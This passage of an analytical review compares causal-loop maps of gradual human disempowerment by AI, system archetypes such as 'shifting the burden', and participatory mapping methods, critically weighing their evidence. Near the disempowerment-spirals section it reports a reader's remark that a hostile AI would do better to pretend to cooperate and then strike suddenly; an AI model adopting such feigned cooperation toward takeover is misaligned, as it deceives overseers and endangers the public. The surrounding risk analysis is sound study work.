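The diagram has no labelled balancing loop, although one of Kilian's examples contains one. He describes how US limits on advanced chip sales to China led to a black market and sped up Chinese chip production, and he presents this as escalation between rivals. It is also a balancing loop, because the limits make chips scarcer in China, and scarcity encourages smuggling and domestic production, which make chips less scarce. This loop counteracts the US policy, so a diagram without it would make chip controls look more effective than they are.

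Kilian also proposes a structural risk index, similar to the ratings of political stability that governments and investors use. It has four dimensions with two variables each:

| Dimension | Variables | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| AI diffusion | Acceleration, propagation | How fast AI advances and how widely it spreads |
| Integration | Commercial, defence | How quickly businesses and armed forces adopt it |
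| AI policy | Increase, decrease | New rules and their enforcement, against refusals and withdrawals |
| Dependence | Individual, organisational | How much people and firms rely on AI |

Data for the index would come from sources such as the OECD and Stanford's AI Index, with expert judgement for variables that lack ready statistics, such as military adoption. Analysts would convert every variable to a common scale, such as 1 to 10, and calculate a total for a country, an organisation or the world. Kilian says the index tracks the forces behind structural risk and does not estimate the probability of any particular harm.

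Combining the dimensions of a causal map into one total removes the causal links between them, which matters for a risk that consists of feedback. Suppose analysts score each dimension from 1 to 10, with 10 as the most worrying, and add the scores. A country with 8 for diffusion, 8 for integration, 2 for policy and 2 for dependence gets 20, as does a country with 2, 2, 8 and 8. In the first country, AI is spreading quickly, but rules are strict and people can still manage without it. The second has little AI, but its rules are weak and the few organisations that use AI rely on it heavily. The two countries need different policies, which only the separate scores show.

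The policy score can also be misleading, because a government may pass many AI laws in response to harm that is already serious, and a good score would then accompany high risk. Kilian partly allows for this by counting enforcement as well as proposals. He would also use the index to set the starting conditions of simulations in which many people, companies and states follow simple rules, and modellers would then have to specify the direction of influence between policy and harm.

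### Kasirzadeh's perfect storm

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the "decisive" route, a superintelligent system causes the disaster abruptly. On the "accumulative" route, smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor. Gradual disempowerment does not require such a collapse, since people could lose influence while power stations, shops and ministries keep working.

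She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER" after the initials of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. In it, automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent own over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Politicians have proposed a universal basic income, but companies resist the taxes that would fund it. False content has made public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and states are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

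Some elements of the scenario already exist. Researchers have used drug-discovery software to design toxic substances, and Kasirzadeh cites the Greek and Polish governments' use of phone-hacking software against opponents and activists. However, the figures for 2040 are hypothetical, as are the connections that turn separate problems into one collapse. The scenario can show that such a sequence is conceivable, but not how likely it is.

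Kasirzadeh draws clusters of AI problems connected in a network, without signs on the arrows, and describes the loops in her text. In the income loop, people who already have resources gain most from AI, which puts them in a better position to gain again. In financial markets, automated trading systems react to one another and amplify price movements. In a political loop, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions.

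From this she concludes that regulators should watch many sectors and share their findings, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. She would combine this with central oversight of the most advanced AI. She also wants researchers to simulate the accumulative route with system dynamics, and regards that route as no less plausible in advance than the decisive one.

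### Humayoon's nine loops

Humayoon (2025), in *Systemic Erosion in Advanced Economies*, has produced the most detailed set of loops. It is an individual's working paper, which he summarised on Futurium, a European Commission discussion platform. A post there does not carry the Commission's endorsement. The summary describes nine numbered loops, although Humayoon explains that L7 is a state of the whole system and not a loop in the same sense. That leaves eight:

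| Loop | How it is meant to run |
|---|---|
| L1 Corporate automation | Firms automate, wages and spending fall, revenue falls, firms automate more |
| L2 Financial cascade | Households borrow to replace lost income, defaults rise, credit contracts |
| L3 Institutional erosion | Tax revenue falls, public services and trust decline, reform becomes harder |
| L4 Global dependency | Countries without their own AI pay foreign providers and find it harder to switch |
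| L5 Rote conditioning | Schools teach routine work that AI then takes over |
| L6 Cognitive stratification | Entry-level jobs disappear and income concentrates at the top |
| L8 Energy constraint | AI raises energy demand and costs, and firms automate to save money |
| L9 Institutional distraction | Governments treat symptoms while the other loops continue |

Humayoon worries more about how the loops undermine possible remedies than about the speed of any one loop. A government could respond to unemployment by borrowing, but a financial crisis makes credit scarce. It could raise taxes, but falling wages shrink the tax base. It could reform its schools and job centres, but it has lost the staff needed to do it. L7 is the state in which these problems occur at about the same time, so solving them one after another no longer works.

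He calls the fiscal part of this argument the redistribution paradox. Payments to people who lose their income need tax revenue, which falls along with that income. He concludes that governments should build up a fund while growth is still strong, in Stage 2 of his six stages, when people can already see the problems but banks, treasuries and ministries still function. The advice is sensible if his diagnosis is right, and the diagnosis can be tested before the later stages arrive. The indicators he proposes include the wage share of national income, household debt relative to income, and public-sector pay compared with private pay. If firms automated heavily and the wage share stayed level, L1 would lose much of its support.

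The indicators so far come without data. Humayoon offers the full paper, including the mathematical modelling, on request, so readers of the public summary can judge only the reasoning. Some of the plus and minus signs on the arrows are doubtful. L1 is a reinforcing loop because falling revenue is supposed to make firms automate more, but a firm with shrinking sales also has less money to invest and less reason to produce more. If that effect is stronger, the arrow from revenue to automation has a plus sign. L1 then has only one minus sign and becomes a balancing loop, in which automation reduces the demand that would have paid for more automation. L8 raises a similar question, because higher energy prices make AI more expensive to run.

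Humayoon's last stage is an economy that has settled into low growth and high inequality, but his eight loops do not explain why the decline stops there. For it to stop, either each round must be weaker than the last, or a balancing loop must take over, perhaps because people keep buying food and housing even when their wages fall.

In May 2026 a reader of the post argued that Europe's weak points, such as its reliance on taxing labour and its slow administrations, are much older than AI. The reader thought South Korea and China, where the state coordinates industry more closely, might escape some of the loops. Humayoon agreed that the analysis needs to be adjusted for each country. The eight loops are therefore best treated as possibilities to check in each economy.

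### The maps side by side

The table compares the maps by form and evidence. A balancing loop can exist only in a map whose arrows represent causes and can form a loop, so the count of balancing loops does not apply to three of the maps.

| Map | Form | Evidence | Balancing loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum | Acyclic fault trees and influence diagrams | Published literature on superintelligence | Not applicable |
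| Cottier and Shah | Map of hypotheses, arrows carry evidence | Published arguments and the makers' judgement | Not applicable |
| Clarke and colleagues | Acyclic graph, arrows carry probabilistic influence | Literature review and experts | Not applicable |
| Kilian | Cyclic, two reinforcing loops | Literature, historical and current examples | None labelled |
| Kasirzadeh | Cyclic in the text, unsigned network in the drawing | Thought experiment and published examples of its parts | None traced, though a note mentions negative feedback |
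| Humayoon | Cyclic, eight loops | The author's reasoning, with indicators but no data | None |

The zeros in the last column are there because the mapmakers set out to explain how things could go wrong. They are not evidence that society lacks ways to correct itself. The nine-variable map in the previous section has one balancing loop, through public opposition, and it would be easy to add more.

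### Jedlička's objection

Jedlička thinks this selection distorts the picture. He criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for using only harmful feedback and leaving out opposition, and he blames the systems approach itself. That approach describes society as interacting systems, and sociologists criticised it as early as the 1950s for neglecting conflict and people's capacity to act.

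His alternative starts from how people interpret AI. He argues that workers respond to what they believe automation means for them, rather than to automation itself, and that a shared belief can become the basis of a movement. His main example is Marx's account of class conflict, because political movements took it up and changed the society it described. He also cites resistance to machines by the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–12, and in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. Recent cases include hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data and the Writers Guild of America's demands in 2023 for rules on the use of AI.

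The claim about feedback is wrong about Kasirzadeh's paper if taken literally. Kasirzadeh writes that society's capacity to correct itself diminishes as disruptions accumulate, which assumes that it had this capacity. In a note, she asks how to recognise the threshold beyond which negative feedback can no longer contain an escalating process. The line in her graph of the accumulative route zigzags to allow for temporary recoveries. The claim is also wrong about Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument depends on balancing loops that AI weakens.

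The criticism about conflict has more substance. Citizens in Kasirzadeh's account resist surveillance, but their resistance only produces more of it. People protest and riot in 2040 after the blackouts, when it is too late to change anything. Nobody in the scenario organises a party, wins an election or forces a company to withdraw a product. Jedlička also notes that Kulveit and colleagues treat revolt only briefly. Elsewhere in his paper he makes the more careful and accurate claim that both accounts give collective action limited attention.

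They disagree about the sign of the arrow from resistance to surveillance. In Kasirzadeh's loop, surveillance increases resistance and resistance increases surveillance, so both arrows have a plus and the loop reinforces. If resistance instead led courts or parliaments to restrict surveillance, the second arrow would have a minus and the loop would balance. Both have happened in different countries, and which to expect depends on whether the courts are independent and the elections competitive. Neither author sets out such a condition for the loop.

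### A reply to the objection

The best reply to Jedlička is that conflict does not necessarily slow a harmful process. He imagines two opposing blocs, one of people whose living depends on the AI industry and one of people who have lost work or autonomy because of it. If each bloc's organising alarms the other and makes it organise harder, the loop between them is reinforcing. A government that fears unrest may then spend more on AI for policing. Jedlička himself expects some of the most serious disruptions to come from people's reactions to the prospect of advanced AI. Conflict makes more outcomes possible, including some that are worse than gradual decline.

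Jedlička's historical cases also support the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. He grants that the direct effects of the Luddites and the Swing rioters were often short-lived, and mechanisation continued. British workers gained more in the following century, when factories and armies still needed them in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this need for workers, which was a source of their strength.

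Much depends on timing. Jedlička points out that AI threatens many skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than workers in earlier waves of automation. They can still strike, as Hollywood writers did in 2023. He also stresses that early choices can be hard to reverse, citing the Gauge Act of 1846, in which Parliament settled the dispute over the width of British railway tracks. Rules that workers win while firms still need their labour might last in the same way. Early choices could equally favour the companies if governments build their services around one firm's AI before any opposition forms.

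Jedlička's point about differences between countries is harder to answer. He expects the European Union, with its stronger labour protection, and China, with its tighter political control, to absorb AI at different speeds from the United States. A map with a single variable for protective policy averages over these differences. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that competition between states pushes strict countries to relax their rules, but that is a further causal claim, and showing it would require separate variables for each country and arrows between them.

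His emphasis on interpretation also points to a variable that most of these maps lack, which is what people believe AI is doing to them. Humayoon comes closest with L9, in which concentrated wealth shapes public debate and keeps people from diagnosing the problem correctly, but in that loop belief only makes matters worse. A mapmaker could add "public concern about losing influence", with an arrow from substitution and another to political organising. Published warnings, including the maps themselves, would also affect this concern. A warning may help prevent the outcome it describes by leading people to organise in time, or help bring it about by persuading them that resistance is pointless.

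## Recurring loop patterns applied to dependence on AI

Kilian, Kasirzadeh and Humayoon each described new loops for their own problems. A modeller can also start from a system archetype, a small arrangement of loops that recurs in many systems and tends to produce similar behaviour in each. Two archetypes are relevant to the worry that people will come to depend on AI. In "shifting the burden", a quick fix relieves a problem while the capacity for a lasting solution decays. In "success to the successful", early gains attract the resources that produce further gains.

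### Where the archetypes come from

In 1980 Forrester guessed that about twenty basic structures would cover 90 per cent of the policy issues that most managers face. According to The Systems Thinker's *“Positive” Systems Archetypes*, Jennifer Kemeny, Michael Goodman and Peter Senge drew on his work a few years later to describe eight recurring patterns. The list has since grown to ten. Kim (1992), in *Systems Archetypes I*, also credits Sterman and two colleagues at MIT. Senge was the first to call the patterns archetypes, in his 1990 book *The Fifth Discipline*.

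It puzzled the system dynamicist Eric Wolstenholme that there were so many of them. Wolstenholme (2004), in *Using generic system archetypes to support thinking and modelling*, reduces them to four. In his scheme, someone acts to create one loop and unintentionally sets off another. Either loop can be reinforcing or balancing, which gives four combinations:

| Generic form | Intended loop | Unintended loop | Familiar archetypes |
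|---|---|---|---|
| Underachievement | Reinforcing | Balancing | Limits to success, tragedy of the commons, growth and underinvestment |
| Out of control | Balancing | Reinforcing | Shifting the burden, fixes that fail, accidental adversaries |
| Relative achievement | Reinforcing | Reinforcing | Success to the successful |
| Relative control | Balancing | Balancing | Escalation, drifting goals |

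Wolstenholme adds that the boundaries between departments often hide the unintended loop from the people who start it. In his example, British hospitals that are short of beds discharge patients early. Some fall ill again at home and return, taking up the beds the policy was meant to free. Something similar could happen with AI if one department saves time by using it and a different one trains new staff.

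### Shifting the burden

*The System Archetypes* (Braun, 2002) illustrates the pattern with a factory that struggles whenever production requirements change. Each time, managers call in the research staff, who know the product well and solve the problem. The managers then see no reason to train the production staff, who become disaffected and leave, which makes the factory depend even more on the research staff.

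Suppose a planning office receives more building applications than its staff can assess. It can give some of the applications to an AI system, or train and hire people. The table lists the links, using the same sign rules as the map of gradual disempowerment.

| Cause | Effect | Sign | Delay | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog | Delegation to AI | + | | B1, R1 |
| Delegation to AI | Backlog | − | | B1 |
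| Backlog | Training and hiring | + | | B2 |
| Training and hiring | Staff's capacity to judge | + | yes | B2 |
| Staff's capacity to judge | Backlog | − | | B2, R1 |
| Delegation to AI | Cases that staff decide themselves | − | | R1 |
| Cases that staff decide themselves | Staff's capacity to judge | + | yes | R1 |

B1 is the quick fix and B2 is the lasting solution, but once B1 has removed the backlog, people feel little need for B2. R1 makes the choice of B1 hard to undo. Staff who decide fewer cases get less practice, so the office can handle less on its own and has to delegate more.

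Suppose an office receives 120 applications each week and its staff can judge 100. The office gives the other 20 to an AI system, finds that this works well, and increases the system's share to 60. Some years later, several experienced people have retired, their successors have had little practice, and the staff could judge only 70 applications without help. The office now needs the AI system for 50 applications a week, up from 20. The backlog has been zero the whole time, so a manager who watches the backlog sees nothing wrong.

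The pattern holds in the planning office only under these conditions:

- Delegation relieves the backlog, at least for a while.
- Staff lose capacity when they decide fewer cases.
- Lower capacity leads the office to delegate more.
- Rebuilding the capacity takes longer than extending the delegation.
- The office still needs people's judgement, so the AI system is not itself the lasting solution.

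The loss of capacity has good general support. Sastry (1998), in *Archetypal self-reinforcing structures in organizations*, reviewed research on learning by doing, in which costs and errors fall as an organisation gains experience. That experience can quickly lose its value through forgetting, staff turnover, lost records and interruptions in practice. Kim, in *Shifting the Burden*, describes a manufacturer that is short of engineers and repeatedly outsources its design work, which reduces its own engineering capability each time. This evidence concerns factories and contractors, so it doesn't show how quickly people who work with AI lose capacity.

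A study that found people performing worse after a period of using AI would support only the link from delegation to capacity. The archetype also needs the return link, in which declining staff skill leads the office to delegate more. If the office would have delegated just as much with highly skilled staff because the AI system was cheap, R1 does not exist, even though skill has declined.

The most disputable condition is that the office still needs people's judgement. Calculators have weakened many people's arithmetic, but few would call them a mere quick fix. Kim concedes that whether a solution is symptomatic or fundamental often depends on perspective. The Systems Thinker's *Shifting the Burden Revisited* adds that each search for a root cause uncovers further layers. If the aim is only to clear the backlog, a reliable AI system may be the lasting solution. But staff also need judgement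 to notice when the system is wrong and to overrule it. That use of judgement matters more for gradual disempowerment, so a modeller should define the variable as the capacity to check and overrule AI.

### Sahoo's chain from slow deliberation to lost capacity

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, applies a similar pattern to governments in a future where AI helps allocate public resources. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower, less visible risks. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that select information to hold people's attention make sudden, emotional events look more urgent than they are. Institutions feel pressure to respond at once, come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, and delegate more decisions to AI. Officials lose expertise and standing, and eventually nobody can contest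 the AI's recommendations. Elections continue and parliaments still pass budgets, but people no longer make the important decisions.

Sahoo expresses the loss of capacity as an equation. Each year, an institution loses 8 per cent of its capacity multiplied by the share of decisions it has delegated, and another 9 per cent if the capacity lies unused. An institution that delegates everything would therefore lose 17 per cent a year, and half its capacity in less than four years. Delegation also rises as capacity falls. With these rates, Sahoo finds that capacity drops below the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Slower rates give 40 to 50 years and faster ones 8 to 12. Because capacity crosses the threshold in all three cases, Sahoo concludes that only the timing is uncertain.

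That conclusion follows from the form of the equation, not from evidence about institutions. The equation has no term for anything that could raise capacity, such as training, recruitment or reform after a scandal, so any lasting delegation pushes capacity towards zero, whatever the rates. The paper also reports that capacity recovers if governments thoroughly redesign their institutions, but the equation as printed cannot produce a recovery.

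The evidence for the rates is weak. Sahoo cites a paper titled "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory" for the claim that complex skills decline by 10 to 20 per cent a month without practice. Sahoo cites another source for monthly losses of 5 to 15 per cent and converts these to 8 to 12 per cent a year, although a loss of 5 per cent a month compounds to about 46 per cent a year.

Sahoo tests the model against US federal spending on prevention and long-term planning, which reportedly fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from about 86 to 52 per cent of all federal spending. These percentages imply a total budget of less than $180 billion, but the actual budget is trillions of dollars. Even correct figures would show at most that crises crowd out prevention, because governments were not delegating such decisions to AI for most of this period.

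Sahoo's proposed indicators are more useful than the simulation. They include how often officials challenge an AI system's recommendations and how long prevention experts stay in their jobs. If officials challenge fewer recommendations, they may have lost the ability to find mistakes, or the recommendations may have improved. An institution could tell the difference by adding deliberate errors to the recommendations and counting how many its officials catch.

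### When nobody can see the errors

The planning office can see its backlog shrink, but the results of some decisions are much harder to judge. For these decisions, Pilditch describes what he calls the reasoning under uncertainty trap. Reasoning under uncertainty means drawing conclusions about the future from incomplete information. In his running example, government analysts turn to large language models for help with forecasting geopolitical events, because the task is hard and they rarely get clear feedback.

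The AI's forecasts sound plausible and nobody can show that they are wrong, so the analysts come to trust them. Managers see less reason to pay for slow human forecasting, and the organisation loses the people who could have checked them. Newer models write more convincingly, whether or not they are more accurate, and other organisations adopt them because they fear falling behind. Many institutions then rely on the same advice and make the same mistakes, and fewer try an alternative that might have revealed the problem.

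A diagram of the trap therefore needs separate variables for the quality of decisions and for how good people think they are. In the planning office, the loop that sustains delegation depends on a real improvement in decisions, whereas in Pilditch's example it may depend only on the analysts' impression that decisions are better. If the forecasts are poor enough to create new crises that need forecasting, the pattern is closer to "fixes that fail". Braun distinguishes the two patterns by whether the quick fix makes the original problem worse.

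Pilditch gives reasons for each link in the trap but does not measure any of them. In 2024 he saw little evidence that language models were good at this kind of reasoning, so that premise needs checking against current models. He also accepts that the same loops of trust and imitation would spread a benefit if AI became more accurate than people, even without being perfect. Human skill would still decline, though, and people would depend on an accuracy they could no longer check.

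The trap also depends on poor feedback about whether judgements were right. Some geopolitical forecasts can be checked within months. An organisation that scored its human and AI forecasts against events would know which to trust, and this would weaken the loop from unnoticed errors to greater trust. The loop would persist for questions that take decades to settle, or for policies whose alternatives nobody tries.

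### Disempowerment spirals

In "shifting the burden", a quick fix weakens people's capacity, but sometimes the threat itself does. In *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt (2025) define a disempowerment spiral as a feedback loop in which a threat reduces an actor's capacity to respond to it. They describe a criminal organisation that gradually takes control of a city by intimidating witnesses and corrupting the police, which gives it more power to weaken the remaining resistance. Similarly, HIV weakens the immune system, and depression reduces the energy a person needs to seek help.

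*Disempowerment spirals* separates three capacities: noticing a problem and working out what to do, carrying out the response, and coordinating with others. Delegating judgement to AI would first affect the ability to notice and reason, and could then affect the ability to act if public services no longer ran without the AI system. The essay also places the point of no return well before the collapse. A country at war, for example, may lose the industry it needs to make weapons long before it surrenders. For the planning office, that point might come when the last person able to train others retires, even though the office still has staff and issues decisions.

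Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt think most existential risks would involve such a spiral, but admit they have no tight argument for this. Their examples are mostly of systems that failed, though some cities have broken the power of organised crime and many people recover from depression. Without a count of such recoveries, the examples show that a spiral can become irreversible but not how often it does.

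A reader of *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* replied that the public already distrusts AI and will probably react once its power becomes visible. The reader added that a hostile AI would do better to pretend to cooperate and then strike suddenly. This is a fair point about an AI that is trying to take power, but the planning office's AI is not doing that, and the public has little reason to react to an empty backlog.

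### Success to the successful

In this archetype, two parties compete for the same resources. In Braun's example, one of two call centres for some reason gets more money at the start and performs better. Managers then use the other's poor results to justify not investing in it.

An insurer that divides its claims budget between an AI system and its staff could fall into the same pattern. If it moves money to the AI system, the system improves and handles more claims, and the insurer favours it again in the next budget. The move also leaves less money for staff, which lowers their performance and makes the insurer more willing to move money to the AI system. The first loop has no minus signs and the second has two, so both are reinforcing. Both could run the other way if the insurer first gave extra money to its staff.

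The pattern requires the following:

- The AI system and the staff compete for the same limited resources.
- More resources lead to better results.
- Results determine who gets the next share.
- With equal resources, the staff could have done as well.

If staff could not have done as well, the insurer has chosen the better option. Braun stresses that the archetype cannot show whether a gap comes from merit or from starting conditions. It can only prompt managers to trace the gap's history. The insurer's AI system, for example, may look faster because it receives the simple claims while people handle the disputed ones.

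Sastry also reviewed research on escalation of commitment, in which organisations find it harder to abandon a course of action the more they have invested in it, even when it is going badly. An insurer caught in this process would keep funding its AI system without the good results that "success to the successful" requires, so continued spending on AI is not proof of that pattern either.

Across a whole economy, the two parties would be the firms that own AI and the workers it replaces. The firms' profits pay for more research and computing power, which bring more profits. Workers with lower incomes have less money for training, savings and unions, so their position weakens further.

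Labour's share of US output stayed stable for a long time while owners of machines reinvested their profits, which gives some reason to doubt the economy-wide version of this pattern. But those machines needed workers to run them, so investment in machines often made workers more valuable too, and owners and workers did not compete for the same resources in the way the archetype requires. The economy-wide version therefore depends on Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that AI could replace people in nearly all work.

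Market concentration is only indirect evidence here, because wages could hold up in an AI market dominated by one company, and labour's share of income could collapse in a market with hundreds of competitors. To learn whether early gains lead to later ones among AI firms, a researcher would have to follow the same firms over time and check whether early leaders stayed ahead of rivals with equally good products. To learn about workers, the researcher would need to track labour's share of income and how much workers can afford to invest in themselves.

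The condition of equal ability also matters less for an economy than for an insurer. A firm that drops the weaker of two products may be making a sound decision. But workers who lose out to a better technology are still citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that their political influence depends partly on their economic role. Losing that influence would be just as serious if AI had outcompeted workers entirely on merit.

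### Do archetypes fit any story?

Kim compares archetypes to a paint-by-numbers set because users can fit real examples into the appropriate pattern. The comparison also suggests the main objection, that users who expect to find a pattern will find one. Sastry quotes two advocates who say that people worry about applying the wrong archetype and making things worse, but that this does not happen in practice. If so, either users are very good at choosing archetypes, or they have no way to learn afterwards that they chose badly.

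Lane and Smart (1996) argued in *Reinterpreting 'generic structure'* that system dynamicists used the term "generic structure" for three different ideas and should separate them. Lane later judged archetypes to be much the weakest of the three in *Can We Have Confidence In Generic Structures?*. The other two are working simulation models, whose behaviour a modeller can calculate and compare with records. With an archetype, users have to guess from a drawing how the system will behave, and people are bad at this. He called archetypes analogies that may "feel right". He also noted that modellers could invent new archetypes by rearranging loops and delays and then looking for situations to match, so the published list is not complete. Still, he thought that archetypes seem realistic and easy to use to groups, and draw people into discussing feedback.

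Wolstenholme shares some of this worry, and warns that it is easy to see an archetype in every pair of loops. He requires a true archetype to begin with a deliberate choice, such as the decision to discharge patients early. The planning office and insurer cases meet this requirement. The contest between AI firms and workers does not clearly meet it, because the division of an economy's resources between them results from the separate choices of many investors and employers, not from a single decision.

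A more demanding test compares one archetype with its rivals. Suppose that a planning office uses more AI each year while its staff become less skilled. At least five explanations fit those two facts, but they differ in what else should be true:

| Explanation | What it implies | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting the burden | Results stay good, but staff do worse without AI than before, and the office delegates more as a result | Delegation grows just as fast in offices whose staff keep their skills |
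| Fixes that fail | AI decisions create new work, such as appeals, and the backlog returns | The backlog stays low for years |
| Success to the successful | AI leads because it received more money first | Offices that first invested in staff end up with the same preference for AI |
| Drifting goals | The office accepts worse decisions than it used to | Independent reviewers find the same quality as before |
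| Replacement without a loop | AI takes over because it improves, whatever happens to staff skill | Delegation grows faster where staff have lost skill |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. An organisation with many similar offices could tell them apart by choosing some offices at random and having staff there decide a fifth of their cases without AI. After a few years it could compare staff skill, the quality of decisions and the demand for more AI in both groups. If the staff who kept practising were more skilled but their offices wanted just as much additional AI, then relying on AI would have reduced skill, but "shifting the burden" would be the wrong explanation for the growth of AI use.

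Sastry reports that Sterman gave similar advice, to treat archetypes as working hypotheses and test them by computer simulation. In 1998 she saw little sign that modellers were following it. She proposed starting instead with processes that organisational researchers had studied in experiments, field studies and case histories, such as learning by doing. For dependence on AI, that would mean starting from measured rates of forgetting and turnover among people who work with AI, and adding the loop back to delegation only where the data support it.

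## Building the map with a group

One researcher or a small team drew most of the maps described so far. People inside a system often know things that these researchers do not. Clerks in the planning office, for example, know whether they still read the AI system's decisions before signing them. In a participatory exercise, people from inside the system draw the map themselves, usually with a facilitator who runs the discussion and keeps everyone to the drawing rules.

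Building the map with a group can improve the map and change the participants, who may understand the problem better, agree more or act differently. These effects need separate evidence, because a group can agree on a map that is wrong.

### Who controls the model

Group model building grew out of system dynamics in the 1990s, mainly through the work of Jac Vennix at Nijmegen and of David Andersen and George Richardson at Albany. The client, an organisation with a difficult decision to make, assembles people who each know part of the problem. Most groups have between 5 and 12 members, as Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom found in *Group Model Building*, an early review of 81 projects.

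Richardson and Andersen divide the work of running a session among five people. The facilitator leads the discussion, the modeller turns it into a model, a process coach watches how the group is working, a recorder takes notes, and a gatekeeper connects the team to the client. Andersen and Richardson also introduced scripts, which are short planned exercises with set instructions and a definite product. In one common script, everyone writes down variables alone and then reads them out in turn, so the most confident speaker can't set the whole agenda. Their intensive design takes about 18 hours of each participant's time over two days.

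The client chooses the question and participants choose the variables and arrows, but modellers often take control once the model needs equations. Rouwette and colleagues looked at 52 numerical projects with clients other than students and found reports of the client taking any part in writing the equations in only 31. In nine of those 31, the consultants wrote the equations and let participants suggest changes. About a quarter of all the projects started from a model prepared in advance.

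Community-based system dynamics, which Peter Hovmand set out in a 2014 book, uses similar exercises with neighbourhoods and other communities. Local people join the team that plans the sessions, and some learn to facilitate. The aim is for the community to keep the skill and use the model to argue for changes after the researchers leave.

Barbrook-Johnson and Penn developed participatory systems mapping over about ten years, mostly with public bodies. They use it to build large causal maps, often with 50 to 100 variables, which they analyse as networks without simulating them. They had started with fuzzy cognitive maps, which attach weights to the arrows, but moved away from them because the researcher's choice of formula often affected the results more than the participants' input did.

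| | Group model building | Community-based system dynamics | Participatory systems mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | The client organisation | The community and researchers together | The commissioning body and stakeholders |
| Who draws the map | Participants, with a modeller | Participants, often with local facilitators | Participants, who gradually take over from the facilitator |
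| Who can change it later | Usually the modeller | Community members who have learned the method | The stakeholders, who own the map |
| What happens to it | Discussion, and often simulation | Discussion, sometimes simulation, and campaigning | Network analysis |

The table describes how each procedure is meant to work. A community group that depends on a university for funding and software may have less control than the table indicates.

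### One workshop, step by step

Suppose a parliamentary committee wants to know how people could lose political influence as AI replaces their work, and commissions a participatory systems map. The organisers first set a boundary, such as one country over the next twenty years. They invite tax officials, trade unionists, employers, people from an AI company, journalists and people who live on benefits. They also invite someone who doubts there is a problem, because that person will challenge arrows the others take for granted.

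The facilitator begins by explaining the drawing rules. Beginners often take a plus sign to mean that an influence is good, so a lobbyist might put a plus on the arrow from lobbying to protective policy even if lobbying weakens that policy. Ten minutes on the rules can save the group from finding such mistakes two hours later.

The group then places its focal factor, the outcome it cares about, on the map. Here, that is "citizens' political influence". Everyone writes down whatever affects it or is affected by it, and the group merges duplicates. This takes up much of the first session, and participants may feel they are getting nowhere. Once the group has settled on the variables, the drawing tends to speed up until the facilitator has to slow it down.

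The group adds policies to the map last, because people who start with them tend to draw a straight line from a policy to its intended result. The facilitator asks someone to explain each arrow, and the explanation often leads the group to split it into several. For example, a participant might draw a minus arrow from "AI use in the civil service" to "citizens' political influence" and explain that AI reduces the number of officials, so the state relies less on people's cooperation and citizens lose influence. The group then replaces that arrow with three.

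Participants can mark a link as uncertain if its sign depends on circumstances or if they disagree about it. The link from AI's share of cultural production to people's ability to coordinate would probably need this mark. Participants also note who can control each variable and which variables are vulnerable to outside events. The organisers then take the map back to participants for correction, usually more than once.

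A map with 80 variables is too crowded to read, so the analyst works with smaller pieces of it. The analyst picks a starting variable, either because participants think it is important or because it has unusually many connections, then follows the arrows one, two or three steps forwards or backwards. Another option is to find every path between two variables.

The nine-variable map of gradual disempowerment is small enough to analyse by hand. AI substitution has the most outgoing arrows and protective policy has the most incoming ones, with three each. Tracing the arrows two steps back from citizens' political influence reaches people's income share, their ability to coordinate, AI substitution and AI's share of culture. Protective policy appears only at the third step and lobbying at the fourth. An analyst who stopped after two steps would show the committee economic and cultural causes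 but no political ones.

Two paths lead from lobbying to citizens' political influence. Both pass through protective policy, then one runs through substitution and income and the other through culture and coordination. A scheme that only protected people's incomes would leave the second path open. The committee would also look at who controls each variable. A well-connected variable is an opportunity if the committee controls it and a weakness if a foreign company does.

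Arrow counts can be misleading because they depend on how finely the group divided the subject. If several participants know a lot about lobbying, they may split it into donations, meetings with ministers and paid research. Protective policy would then have five incoming arrows instead of three, even though nothing in the world had changed. The counts also don't show how strong each influence is or how fast it acts.

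### What taking part changes

Most of the evidence consists of reports on single projects. *Group Model Building Wins* (Dwyer and Stave, 2008) reports that 88 per cent of the 107 cases in the published version of the review, *Group model building effectiveness* (2002), had positive results. That figure probably overstates how well the method works. More than three quarters of the studies in the earlier, 81-case version relied largely on what clients said, individually or in group discussions. Clients who have spent weeks on a project and consultants who ran it both have reasons to play down a failure. Rouwette and colleagues also found few reports of negative results, which suggests that unsuccessful projects often go unpublished.

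In 33 of the 81 cases, the report described measurable changes in the organisation, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the organisation would have made them anyway. Akkermans and Vennix studied six projects for *Clients' opinions on group model-building* because little was known about whether the method worked, apart from anecdotes and consultants' assurances.

Rouwette and colleagues discuss two studies that were more rigorous, and both found only modest learning. In one, people understood a problem better after working with a computer simulation, but a control group that used a traditional approach learned about as much. In the other, participants added new concepts and links to their picture of the economy, but it remained far simpler than the experts'. Both studies tested simulations that someone else had built, so they don't show what people learn by drawing a map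 themselves.

Dwyer and Stave compared two groups that advised local governments on urban growth in Las Vegas over the same period. A task force of 17 citizens met 21 times with professional facilitators. The other group, 12 to 15 local government staff, met 42 times and used group model building. Dwyer and Stave sorted 2,769 comments from the meetings by topic. The task force spent less than 5 per cent of its discussion on the causes of the problem and over 40 per cent on solutions. The model-building group moved from the problem to its causes and then to solutions, and scored higher on communication, consensus and commitment.

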